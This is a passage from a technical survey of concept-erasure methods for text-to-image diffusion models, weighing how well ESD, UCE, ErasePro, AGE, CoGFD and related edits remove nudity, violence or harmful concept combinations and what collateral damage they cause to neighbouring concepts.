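The main example is Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character and retrain, but that might be too narrow, because it could miss photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. The developer could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form. That would probably work, but it would remove much more than Spiderman, and nothing in the data shows where to stop between these two extremes.

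They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, so not on the unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey because its training data includes personal photographs of him from places such as Disney World. The named concept survived the removal of its main source, but the model learned it from other pictures of Mickey and did not have to combine mice, gloves and red shorts.

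Neither paper shows an image generator building a forbidden concept entirely from harmless parts. Shumailov and colleagues run no experiments, and their argument concerns language models, which can use a definition in the prompt to carry out a task they were never trained on. Stable Diffusion 1.4 cannot reason from a definition in this way. Newer generators that process prompts with a large language model may come closer.

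An image generator also needs more detail than a definition provides. A language model can answer questions about tigers from the description "a big striped cat," but an image generator might draw an enormous tabby. The description leaves out how the stripes run, how heavy the head is and how the fur changes color along the belly, so the model would have to get those details from somewhere else.

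A model that can only approximate a missing concept will fail far more often on a celebrity than on nudity or violence, because a likeness has to be more exact. A portrait assembled from a description of an actor's hair, jaw and eyes would show a plausible person, but almost never that actor. By contrast, any unclothed figure counts as nude, even with inaccurate anatomy, and any convincing fight counts as violent, whoever is fighting. This difference would help to explain why broad concepts resist erasure, even if the model stores them the same way as specific ones.

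Nudity has more parts that a filter could remove than violence does. A model can learn most of what a nude figure looks like from pictures of swimwear, statues and bare backs, but some anatomy appears almost only in nude pictures, and a sufficiently thorough filter could keep that from the model. People, knives, raised fists and red liquid all occur in peaceful pictures, so a model trained without violent pictures would still see them. It would have to supply the relation between them, and relations were what Liu and colleagues' models combined worst. The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 targeted pornography, so its results can't show whether a model trained without violent pictures could produce violence.

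## What else is lost when nudity or violence is removed?

Erasure can lower a model's image quality in general, which might show up as misshapen trucks or blurred churches. It can also remove constituents of the erased concept that other images need. A model that has lost nudity may draw swimmers, bare shoulders or women in general less well, and one that has lost violence may have trouble with boxers, soldiers or spilled tomato sauce. Researchers have measured the general loss of quality many times but know much less about the loss of constituents, because testing it requires pictures of people and most studies of side effects use objects.

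### The price of a stronger edit

ESD's strength setting, $\eta$, makes the trade-off easy to see. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three strengths. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each of ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, and counted how often a 1,000-category image classifier identified the object correctly.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
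|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 3 removed another 5 percent of the nudity and doubled the damage. Raising it from 3 to 10 removed only another 4 percent and more than doubled the damage again. The ten objects are all unrelated to bodies, so the damage is general, and most of it comes from removing the last few cases of nudity.

Erasing nudity does not cause an unusually large loss by this measure. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD at strength 1 to erase one of the ten objects, average accuracy on the other nine fell from 78 to 63 percent, a bigger drop than the 7 percent loss from erasing nudity at the same strength. Erasing French horns caused the largest drop, from 76 to 49 percent.

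Most papers report general damage as FID, short for Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network turns each generated picture into a vector of features, and does the same for a set of real photographs. FID then compares the two clouds of vectors:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature vectors of the real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula gives zero when the two clouds are identical. The real pictures usually come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and the model generates its pictures from the same captions.

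Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, used FID to compare two versions of their method, ErasePro, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ErasePro is a closed-form edit like UCE. UCE balances erasure against preservation, so its output for the erased concept is usually close to the substitute's but not identical. ErasePro requires an exact match and finds the smallest change to the weights that achieves it. It also spreads the edit over many layers, from the text encoder to cross-attention, so that the later layers need to change less. The researchers had found that the same change ruined the pictures when made in cross-attention but did only mild harm when made in the encoder's first self-attention layer.

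On prompts that named nudity outright, the edit removed it with almost no effect on other concepts. CLIP no longer detected nudity in any of the pictures, and its average score for other concepts stayed at 0.760. I2P was harder, and the researchers made a weaker and a stronger version of the method for it. The table splits NudeNet's detections into two groups because the totals (224 for the weaker version and 180 for the stronger) include feet, armpits and bellies.

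| Method | Chests, buttocks and genitals | Feet, armpits and bellies | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 573 | 661 | 26.06 |
| UCE | 143 | 229 | 27.94 |
| ErasePro, weaker | 100 | 124 | 27.33 |
| ErasePro, stronger | 72 | 108 | 29.64 |

The weaker version beat UCE on both counts and on quality. The stronger version removed 28 more explicit detections but raised FID by another 2.3 points, so here too, removing the last cases reduced quality the most.

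The middle columns show that the stronger version left 13 percent of the detections in the explicit group and 16 percent of those in the harmless group, so the edit removed harmless bare skin almost as thoroughly as explicit nudity. This could mean that the model had become worse at drawing bare skin of any kind, or that the figures were now wearing clothes that covered the belly and feet. Prompts for swimmers or people walking barefoot could separate these explanations, which I2P can't do, but the paper doesn't report any.

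### What FID can't detect

FID values are comparable only within a study. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.50 in tests by Gandikota and colleagues and 26.06 in tests by Chen and colleagues, although both used COCO captions.

An edit can even improve the FID score. ESD at strength 1 lowered FID from 14.50 to 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this may be because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that produces less of it makes images more like COCO's. Accuracy on the ten objects still fell by 7 percent. At strength 3, FID rose to 17.27. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, hardly changed, going from 0.1592 to 0.1585 at strength 1 and 0.1586 at strength 3.

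A more serious problem is that FID averages over everything. Suppose pictures had only one feature, which in the original model has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Now compare two kinds of damage:

- An edit slightly blurs every picture and shifts the feature by 0.2. The distance from the original is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.
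- An edit ruins one picture in a hundred, say those of people lying down, and shifts the feature by 2 in those pictures only. The average moves by 0.02 and the standard deviation rises to about 1.02, so the distance is about 0.0008.

In FID, the mild blur counts about 50 times as much as the loss of an entire kind of picture. An edit could therefore badly damage the model's ability to draw reclining figures and still have an excellent FID. Any study of constituents has to use prompts that name them.

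### Why a concept's neighbors suffer

The algebra of closed-form edits gives one reason to expect damage to related concepts. As with UCE, the output for another word changes in proportion to both the overlap between its vector and the erased concept's, and the distance between the erased concept's old output and the substitute's. Suppose that distance is 10 and the edit makes the erased concept's output match the substitute's exactly, as ErasePro requires. The output for a related concept with an overlap of 0.8 then moves by 8, and the output for an unrelated concept with an overlap of 0.05 moves by 0.5. With a closer substitute, at a distance of 2, the related concept's output moves by only 1.6.

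Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found both effects in fine-tuning experiments, where the algebra holds only loosely. They chose 25 objects in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and electronic equipment. They erased one object at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25, and checked whether a classifier's top five guesses included the right label.

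Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also made the model much worse at other dogs, while most of the trucks and trombones were fine. Sometimes erasing A hurt B more than erasing B hurt A. The oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which the unedited model already drew badly, got worse whatever the researchers erased. Weakly learned concepts are apparently fragile even when they are unrelated to the target, so rare poses and unusual bodies are worth testing after any edit.

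Bui and colleagues also erased nudity, guns, Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. These edits did little harm to the 25 objects, apart from the oboe and the bell cote. This fits the small loss Gandikota and colleagues found at strength 1, and it suggests that moderate erasure of nudity does little general damage. But the 25 objects include no people, clothes, statues or weapons, so the results don't show how erasing nudity or guns affects closely related concepts.

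The researchers erased one object from each of the five groups, trying seven substitutes for each object. A synonym did the least damage but failed to erase the object. Unrelated substitutes did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Replacing the springer with its general category, "dog", still damaged images of other dogs. The best substitute in all five groups was a close relative that was clearly a different thing, such as another breed of spaniel for the springer or a moving van for the garbage truck.

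Their method, AGE, automates the choice. It trains the edited model $\theta'$ against the original $\theta$ while searching for the substitute $c_t$ that makes the task hardest:

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_t} \Big[ \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

The first term is small when the edited model's output for the erased concept $c_e$ is close to the original model's output for the substitute. The second is small when the edit hasn't changed the output for the substitute. Searching for a substitute that makes the first term large rules out synonyms of $c_e$, because their outputs are too similar to its own. Making the second term large as well finds concepts that the edit is currently disturbing, which tend to be neighbors of $c_e$, and training then repairs the disturbance. In practice,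 the substitute is a blend of a few words from a list of about 100.

With five of ten objects erased at once, the classifier still recognized the other five in 96 percent of images, down from 98 percent before the edit. The figure was 56 percent with ESD and 50 percent with UCE. How well the erasure worked depended heavily on the list of candidate words. When a language model supplied 100 lookalikes for each object, the kept objects survived just as well, but the erased ones disappeared from only 42 percent of their images because the substitutes were too similar to them.

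For nudity, the search for a substitute passed through words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which Bui and colleagues say are related to nudity in general and to feet, but less so to breasts and genitals. The share of I2P images with exposed body parts fell to 1.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for ESD, yet feet survived better than with the other methods. This is one of the few direct signs that the choice of substitute can protect a harmless part of the body while the explicit parts are removed. However, the evidence covers only feet, and Bui and colleagues didn't test whether the model can still draw a person in a swimsuit.

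The paper has no equivalent for violence beyond guns. By the same reasoning, a good substitute for a street fight would be something close, such as boxing or wrestling. The edited model would then still draw people hitting each other, which some developers would count as a failure.

### Which benchmarks include nudity or violence?

Three larger benchmarks look for collateral damage, and they differ in how much they can say about broad concepts.

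*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that pairs more than 100 concepts with their neighbors. Some pairs look alike, such as cats and tigers, while others belong to the same category, like goldfish and guppies, or usually go together, like locks and keys. The researchers tested five erasure methods and used CLIP to check whether each neighbor still appeared. Lookalikes were recognizable in 85 percent of images before erasure, 83 percent after UCE, and 64 to 66 percent after the other four methods.

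Houses and hot air balloons appeared in every image before and after erasure in the detailed results for animals, so the damage was again mostly local. However, recognition is a lenient test, because a picture can get worse while its subject stays recognizable. Eleven volunteers compared pictures of neighboring concepts from the original model and from UCE, and they judged the originals better overall and less distorted.

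Amara and colleagues also tried adding the neighbors to the list of concepts to preserve. This improved the images of tigers and panthers after erasing cats, although some distortions remained. But the more neighbors they protected, the more the cat itself reappeared.

EraseBench includes nudity and violence, pairing nudity with the Venus de Milo, fights with boxing, guns with weapons and blood with veins. Studying constituents requires these comparisons, but the paper doesn't report them individually. It combines all the explicit concepts of each type into one score, the harmonic mean of the shares of targets removed, synonyms removed and neighbors kept. On the group that contains nudity, fights, guns and bikinis, UCE scored 62.6, AdvUnlearn 58.3 and RECELER 56.3.

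Such a score can hide the damage. An edit that removes 90 percent of fights and of their synonyms but leaves boxing in only 40 percent of images scores about 64. An edit that removes 55 percent of fights and 60 percent of the synonyms and keeps 82 percent of the boxing gets about the same score. The first edit is a serious loss for anyone who wants pictures of boxers, while the second leaves 45 percent of the fights.

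*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using everyday objects and no people. Its 5,056 prompts describe 79 objects by combinations of size, color and material, such as "a small red metallic car". Before erasure, CLIP detected the concepts meant to be kept in 92 percent of images. Afterwards, it detected them in 67 percent with UCE and 53 to 58 percent with the other five methods. Detection fell more for concepts closer to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the four methods shown in the paper also stopped the model from drawing a blue chair.

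An edit could remove more than intended and still leave part of the target concept in place. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for specific vehicles, such as cars and bicycles, still produced vehicles more than 90 percent of the time with every method.

They also found a side effect they call attribute leakage. In a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant, "blue" describes the couch. If an edit removes the couch, the model may apply "blue" to the plant instead. The unedited model already gave the second object the wrong attribute in 35 percent of images, and the edits raised this to between 52 and 61 percent. The attention maps show how this happens. In one example, after an edit removed a wooden bench, the cells that made up a bird attended to the word "wooden", and the bird came out wooden.

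Violent prompts are full of descriptive words like "bloodied." If an edit removes the soldier from a prompt for a bloodied soldier and a dog, "bloodied" might attach to the dog instead. The study didn't test this, but if it happened, the image would still be violent, with the dog as the victim instead of the soldier.

Six-CD is the only one of the three to report this kind of damage for nudity and harm as separate categories. Ren and colleagues tested whether an edited model still depicts the rest of a prompt that contains the unwanted concept. For example, a model edited to remove Mickey Mouse should still respond to a prompt for Mickey eating a burger by showing someone eating a burger. They wrote each prompt in two versions, with and without the unwanted concept. The edited model generates an image from the first version, and the in-prompt CLIP score measures how well that image matches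 the second. For nudity and harm, they removed the unwanted words by hand, so what remains would often be a description of the person and the setting.

For every method and category, this score was lower than the ordinary CLIP score on harmless prompts. The comparison is unfair because the two scores come from different prompts, but Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated it with the harmless versions of the same prompts. In one example, the SDD method removed both Iron Man and the fireworks from a lakeside scene.

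MACE lost the most. Ren and colleagues suspect the cause is its segmentation step, which concentrates training on the region containing the concept and leaves the rest of the picture unprotected. When they used MACE to erase styles without that step, it scored well.

A low in-prompt score for nudity still doesn't show what else was lost. The model may have drawn the woman badly or left out the beach behind her. The table summarizes what each study can show about broad concepts.

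| Study | Nudity | Violence | What it checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | Yes | Guns only | 25 objects, no people |
| Amara and colleagues | Only in a combined score | Only in combined scores | Close neighbors, including boxing and a nude statue |
| Saha and colleagues | No | No | Everyday objects, no people |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as part of "harm" | The rest of the same prompt |

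None of them gives a figure for how well a model draws clothed women, swimmers or boxers after losing nudity or violence.

### Losses from filtering the training data

Evidence of how removal affects images of people comes instead from developers who filtered their training data. The clearest case is *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022), in which OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the training data of its image generator, DALL·E 2, and compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data. The model trained on filtered data produced fewer images of women.

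OpenAI suggested two reasons. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, so a filter for sexual content removed more women. The classifiers behind the filter may also have been biased toward flagging pictures of women. The company corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images the filter had made rarer. This largely restored the balance, so the loss of women was a fault of the filter and not a necessary result of removing sexual images.

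The same document has a rare example for violence. When OpenAI prompted both models for images of a military protest, the filtered model almost never drew guns. Whether this counts as damage depends on the developer, because a gun at a protest is an ordinary subject for a news illustration but also one of the things a violence filter is supposed to remove.

Nobody has had such a comparison for Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues note that users of version 2.0 complained of worse pictures and blamed the removal of explicit images. They add that retraining at this scale is so expensive that changes in ability are hard to trace to changes in the data. Stability AI did concede that its filter had removed too many images of people, and relaxed it.

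The complaint returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion transformer. Users who asked for a woman lying on grass got fused torsos and limbs in impossible places. Ars Technica covered the reaction in *New Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024). Many users concluded that Stability AI had filtered out so many nude pictures that the model never learned how bodies fit together.

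This explanation is plausible, because clothes hide the joints and a filter for nudity also tends to catch people in bed or on a beach. But no one has shown that it is correct. Stability AI acknowledged that the release had disappointed users, but it published no version of the model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. The damage could also have come from Medium's fairly small size, from the relative rarity of photographs of people lying down, or from any safety training after the main training. The filter would be a more likely cause if the model had drawn dogs lying down well and people lying down badly after training on equal numbers of pictures of each.

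### Artists have neighbors too

Erasing a narrow concept, such as one artist's style, can also damage its neighbors. In EraseBench, Amara and colleagues erased 15 artists one at a time and then prompted for painters with a similar style, such as Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognized the neighbor, both for these artists and for objects that look alike.

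| Method | Similar artists | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 69 | 85 |
| UCE | 61 | 83 |
| MACE | 49 | 66 |
| ESD | 40 | 66 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27 | 64 |
| RECELER | 23 | 65 |

Recognition fell more for similar artists than for similar objects with every method, even relative to the artists' lower starting rate. RECELER kept a third of the original recognition rate for similar artists and about three quarters for similar objects. It also removed the target artist most thoroughly, with CLIP still recognizing that artist in 9 percent of images, compared with 21 percent for UCE. CLIP is only a rough measure of style, but the paper's examples are consistent with these results. Erasing Monet removed much of what made images in Pissarro's style recognizable.

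Erasing a named style can therefore do as much harm to related concepts as erasing a broad concept does, at least in proportion to how many related concepts each has. But erasing nudity affects more users, because its related concepts include dancers, swimmers and mothers with babies, whereas few people will ever ask a model for a Pissarro.

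## Can a combination be erased while its parts are kept?

A developer may want a model to draw drivers and glasses of beer, but not someone drinking beer at the wheel. Removing all drivers or all beer would prevent that picture, but also many harmless ones. A precise edit would remove only the combination. If a model can assemble nudity or violence from harmless parts, erasing nudity or violence precisely also means removing combinations while keeping their parts.

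### What the pictures should look like afterwards

Suppose a model draws 100 pictures. Thirty show a driver without beer, 20 show beer without a driver, 10 show a driver with a beer, and 40 show neither. Discarding the 10 leaves 90 pictures in which drivers and beer still appear, but never together. If $q$ is the share of unwanted pictures, the remaining distribution is

$$p'(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/(1-q) & \text{if } x \text{ does not show the combination} \\ 0 & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

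Perhaps one in 100 pictures generated for the prompt "a taxi driver" contains a beer. Removing those pictures makes each of the others about 1 percent more likely and changes nothing else, so it is a coherent goal for the model's output.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure in similar terms. On prompts for the target, the edited model should produce unwanted images with at most a small probability $\delta$. On prompts for other concepts, its output should differ from the original model's by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Erasing a combination can satisfy both conditions, because a prompt for a driver with a beer differs from a prompt for a driver or a beer alone.

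A program could produce the distribution $p'$ without changing the model by generating a new picture whenever a perfect checker found the combination. It would almost never need to do this for "a taxi driver". For a prompt that includes both parts, $q$ might be 95 percent, so the program would need 20 attempts on average, and it would end up accepting a picture in which the model had failed to follow the prompt. The developer still has to decide what such a prompt should produce instead, perhaps a driver with a coffee.

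### Why a linear edit can't separate them

UCE and other closed-form edits change the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which act linearly on text vectors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for the two parts, suppose the combination's vector is their sum, and let $\Delta$ be the change an edit makes to one of the matrices. Keeping the parts means that $\Delta a = 0$ and $\Delta b = 0$, so

$$\Delta(a+b) = \Delta a + \Delta b = 0$$

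For example, let "driver" be $(1,0,0)$ and "beer" be $(0,1,0)$, which makes the combination $(1,1,0)$. An edit that changes neither part must have zeros in its first two columns, so every row of $\Delta$ has the form $(0,0,t)$. Multiplying that row by $(1,1,0)$ gives zero for any $t$, so the edit doesn't change the combination either.

The words in a real prompt reach cross-attention as separate vectors rather than as a sum, but as the unicorn example showed, this doesn't help erase a combination if every word keeps its old key and value.

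Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove the general version, that an edit that leaves a set of vectors unchanged also leaves every weighted sum of them unchanged. Their method, Double Projections, uses this guarantee to protect other concepts, and it works well on single objects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still detected the erased object in 0.8 percent of images on average, compared with 7.8 percent for UCE. Accuracy on nine other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. But when both parts of a combination are protected, the guarantee also protects the combination.

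A developer can compromise by accepting some damage to the parts. Suppose the edit should move the combination's output by 9 units, and the developer asks UCE to preserve both parts. In the toy example, UCE's solution with equal weights moves the combination by 6 units and each part by 3. As erasure is given more weight, the combination's movement approaches 9 units and each part's approaches 4.5. Any linear edit that moves the combination must also move at least one part, because the parts' movements add up to the combination's.

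The supplement to *Closed Form Concept Erasure* (2026) proves that when UCE erases one concept, it pushes the target and the kept concepts in the same direction, by different amounts. If "driver with a coffee" replaces "driver with a beer", that direction leads from beer to coffee, so the output for "driver" alone also shifts toward coffee.

The argument has limits because real text vectors aren't exact sums. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the small losses their method still causes to the encoder's mixing of information between words and to the position information in each vector. The same mixing could give a combination a component that neither part has, and an edit could use that component.

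Such a component can't exist in an encoder's embedding layer, which normally assigns each token a fixed vector regardless of its neighbors. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied their method to FLUX by editing its embedding layers, it removed objects almost completely, leaving 1.0 percent compared with 23.9 percent for UCE, and other objects lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. (The paper's text gives 23.9 as UCE's loss on other objects, but its results table gives 2.2 points.) An object such as a cassette player has its own tokens to edit in that layer, but the only tokens for a driver with a beer are those for "driver" and "beer".

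### What the ways out cost

Suppose the encoder gives the combination the vector $(1,1,0.1)$, with a small third entry that neither part has. An edit can now act on that entry alone. To move the output by one unit, $t$ has to be 10, and it would have to be larger if the entry were smaller. The same edit also moves the output by one unit for any other prompt with a third entry of 0.1, and by five units for a prompt with a third entry of 0.5.

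Large edits disturb other concepts even when they avoid the typical vectors for those concepts. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, model the text vectors of kept concepts as clusters, with centers $\mu_r$ and shares $\pi_r$. The expected squared disturbance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta E \rVert^2 = C\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \lVert \Delta \mu_r \rVert^2$$

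where $E$ is the text input for a kept concept and $C$ measures how widely the vectors scatter around their centers. An edit that leaves every center alone makes the second term zero, but the first term remains and grows with the square of the edit. An edit ten times as large causes 100 times as much of this disturbance.

A linear edit can also run out of free directions. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so protecting 768 independent vectors would leave no direction free for the edit. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest protecting only the target's close relatives, or only the strongest directions in a long list. Dropping the weaker directions frees them for the edit, but the protection is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

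The linear argument doesn't apply to a gate, which multiplies the edit by a number close to one when the target is present and close to zero otherwise. In the toy example, a gate that opens when the first two entries add up to more than 1.5 stays shut for "driver" or "beer" alone but opens for both together. Lee and colleagues train a similar gate for each target. In their example, a model should erase Bill Clinton but keep Bill Murray. Both names contain the token "Bill", so the gate has to account for how the tokens relate, and it uses a small attention calculation to do so. They call a perfect gate infeasible, and they tested theirs on celebrities, artistic styles and explicit content, not on combinations of harmless things.

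*DSS* (2026) reports that gates based on text vectors can open in response to sensitive words even when the resulting picture doesn't contain the concept. Features from the middle of the denoising network matched the picture better, but they become available only once generation has started. Gates can also slow generation. The one Shi and colleagues use to find leftover traces of a concept needs an extra pass through the network at every denoising step.

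Another option is to check the picture as it forms. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks once when the structure is visible and again when the details are, and replaces the features of any unwanted concept it finds. This works even if the prompt never mentions the concept, but the checker has to recognize the combination.

Harmful combinations of harmless things are difficult to recognize even in finished pictures. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested six image classifiers on such combinations, and the best found only 53 percent of them. Training on these combinations helped, but less when the pairs of concepts were new. Two retrained classifiers found 91 and 85 percent on pairs used in training, and 68 and 70 percent on new pairs.

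Gating a model is closer to filtering than to forgetting. Han and colleagues make this explicit by defining erasure as running the original model as usual when the prompt's meaning doesn't include the target, and running it on an edited prompt when it does, so the model itself loses nothing. Lee and colleagues add gates without changing the original weights, so anyone who has the file can remove the gates.

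A gate could also form inside the network. Because the network has many nonlinear steps, fine-tuning might teach it to respond differently only when both parts are present. Nobody could detach such a gate, but the model could still draw each part.

### Training a model to keep two things apart

In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a method called CoGFD. They collected ten themes built from harmless parts, with 100 combinations for each. Five themes concern minors who drink, smoke, drive, work or handle weapons. Three others are drunk driving, weapons in schools and smoking during pregnancy. The last two pair Muslims with pork or alcohol, and these images may offend people but don't show anyone in danger.

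The same theme can be worded in many ways, so CoGFD first builds a concept graph. Starting from "kids drink wine", the language model GPT-4 lists the parts (kid, drink, wine), equivalent phrases such as "children consume wine", and narrower cases. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the list, and in one case it caught that "youth drinks beverage" doesn't imply alcohol.

The method then fine-tunes the cross-attention layers. Let $D(m)$ be the total difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for prompt $m$, over the early denoising steps. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, training minimizes

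$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\,D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k)}$$

The first term shrinks as the model's response to the combination moves away from the original. The second grows if the model's response to the parts changes. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which gives the parts more weight. The formula doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the combination.

The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt, for pairs of an object and a painting style. A good result is a low score for the combination and a high score for the parts.

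| Version | Combination | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| CoGFD | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Without the list of parts | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Without equivalent phrases | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Trained on the last quarter of denoising | 31.0 | 30.2 |

CoGFD lowered the combination's score by 10.7 points and the parts' score by 1.7. Without the list of parts, the parts' score fell by 6.4 points. Training on the last quarter of denoising barely affected the combination, presumably because which things appear together is determined earlier, while the outlines form.

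These scores also bear on the linear argument, because CoGFD changes only cross-attention, where the key and value matrices are linear. If the text vector for a sketch of a cat were exactly the sum of the vectors for "sketch" and "cat", changing those two matrices could not have separated the combination from its parts this well. Either the encoder adds something to the combination's vector beyond that sum, or changes to the query matrices, which act on the partly generated image, helped separate them.

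In a further test, Nie and colleagues erased 100 pairs of an object and a style, such as a cat drawn as a sketch, each from a separate copy of the model. They then used classifiers to check whether each copy could still draw the object in other styles and other objects in the same style. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifiers recognized. The SalUn method changes only the weights most sensitive to the target.

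| Method | Same object, other styles | Same style, other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| AC | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn evidently removed the combination largely by removing the style, while FMN did more damage to the object. CoGFD kept both, which is the best evidence so far that an edit can remove a combination and keep its parts. But the researchers trained each model until the classifiers recognized neither the object nor the style in pictures generated for the erased pair. A request for a sketch of a cat therefore produced neither a sketch nor a cat, although a photograph of a cat would have been enough to show that the combination was erased.

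Cats and sketches are also easy to separate, since a model has seen cats in many styles and sketches of many things. The ten harmful themes are a harder test. For each theme, Nie and colleagues gave every method one combination and had people judge 495 pictures of the other 99 combinations. CoGFD produced the fewest inappropriate pictures. However, it had expanded its one combination into a graph, while the other methods worked from a single phrase, so the test doesn't show how ESD or UCE would have done with the same graph.

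### A second test on a larger model

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested CoGFD and eight other methods on SD-XL, using ten pairs of concepts that are harmless on their own. The table gives percentages of images, all generated from ordinary prompts.

| Method | Harmful combination | Single concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SD-XL | 77 | 96 |
| CoGFD | 62 | 95 |
| UCE | 61 | 93 |
| ESD | 60 | 93 |
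| KSCU | 55 | 91 |

The harmful combination still appeared in more than half of the images with every method. CoGFD preserved single concepts slightly better than the other three methods here, but suppressed the combination slightly less than ESD and UCE, which were not designed for combinations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that most of the methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may not work well on SD-XL.

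It is harder to tell whether CoGFD made the model worse at combining things in general. The share of images that contained both requested things fell from 89 to 74 percent on prompts for unrelated risky pairs, but stayed at 90 percent on prompts for safe pairs.

The study also compared unedited models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both requested concepts in 49 percent of images, SD-XL in 77 percent, Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 93 percent and FLUX.1 in 99 percent. The FLUX.1 figure is probably too high, because the researchers had kept only prompts that FLUX.1 drew correctly in an earlier round. Even without FLUX.1, the newer models combine concepts far more reliably, which makes it riskier to leave the parts in place.

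### Removing one object from a scene

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Given a prompt for a yellow car and a green tree, its method is meant to remove the car without turning the tree yellow. The method changes no weights and builds on Semantic Surgery, which subtracts the target's direction from the prompt's vectors.

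The method first looks for words that refer to the target. It uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, to identify a poodle as a mammal, for example, and a rule about compound nouns stops it from treating a baseball bat as a mammal too. After the subtraction, it adjusts the text vectors at three of the 50 denoising steps so that each remaining adjective affects the same part of the picture as its noun.

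Dai and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark from Saha and colleagues. When prompts asked for a specific kind of erased object, such as a poodle after mammals were erased, it still appeared in 10 percent of images, compared with 30 percent for Semantic Surgery and 81 to 84 percent for six methods that edit weights. The kept object took on the erased object's attribute in 38 percent of images, close to the unedited model's 35 percent and far below Semantic Surgery's 82 percent. Generation took about 1.3 times as long as with Semantic Surgery. Dai and colleagues had switched off Semantic Surgery's visual feedback, a step their own method lacks, so the original version of Semantic Surgery might do better than these figures suggest.

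This task is easier than CoGFD's because it is clear which words to erase and which to keep. Deleting the car still leaves a complete request for the tree. In a prompt for a driver with a beer, no word is unwanted by itself. A developer could add a rule that removes the beer whenever a driver is present, and Dai and colleagues' method might carry it out well. But that rule is a gate, and it would miss a beer that the model added unprompted.

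On I2P, the method reduced NudeNet's detections from 751 to 25, compared with 46 for Semantic Surgery. The method was again removing a single target, and Dai and colleagues don't present the result as evidence about combinations.

### Is nudity a combination?

The answer affects which edits could work, and there are at least three possibilities.

Nudity may be a combination of a body, bare skin and a pose, all of which the model also needs for other pictures. If the combination had no direction of its own, a linear edit that kept the parts couldn't remove it, and filtering the training data wouldn't be enough. The developer would need a gate or a check on the picture.

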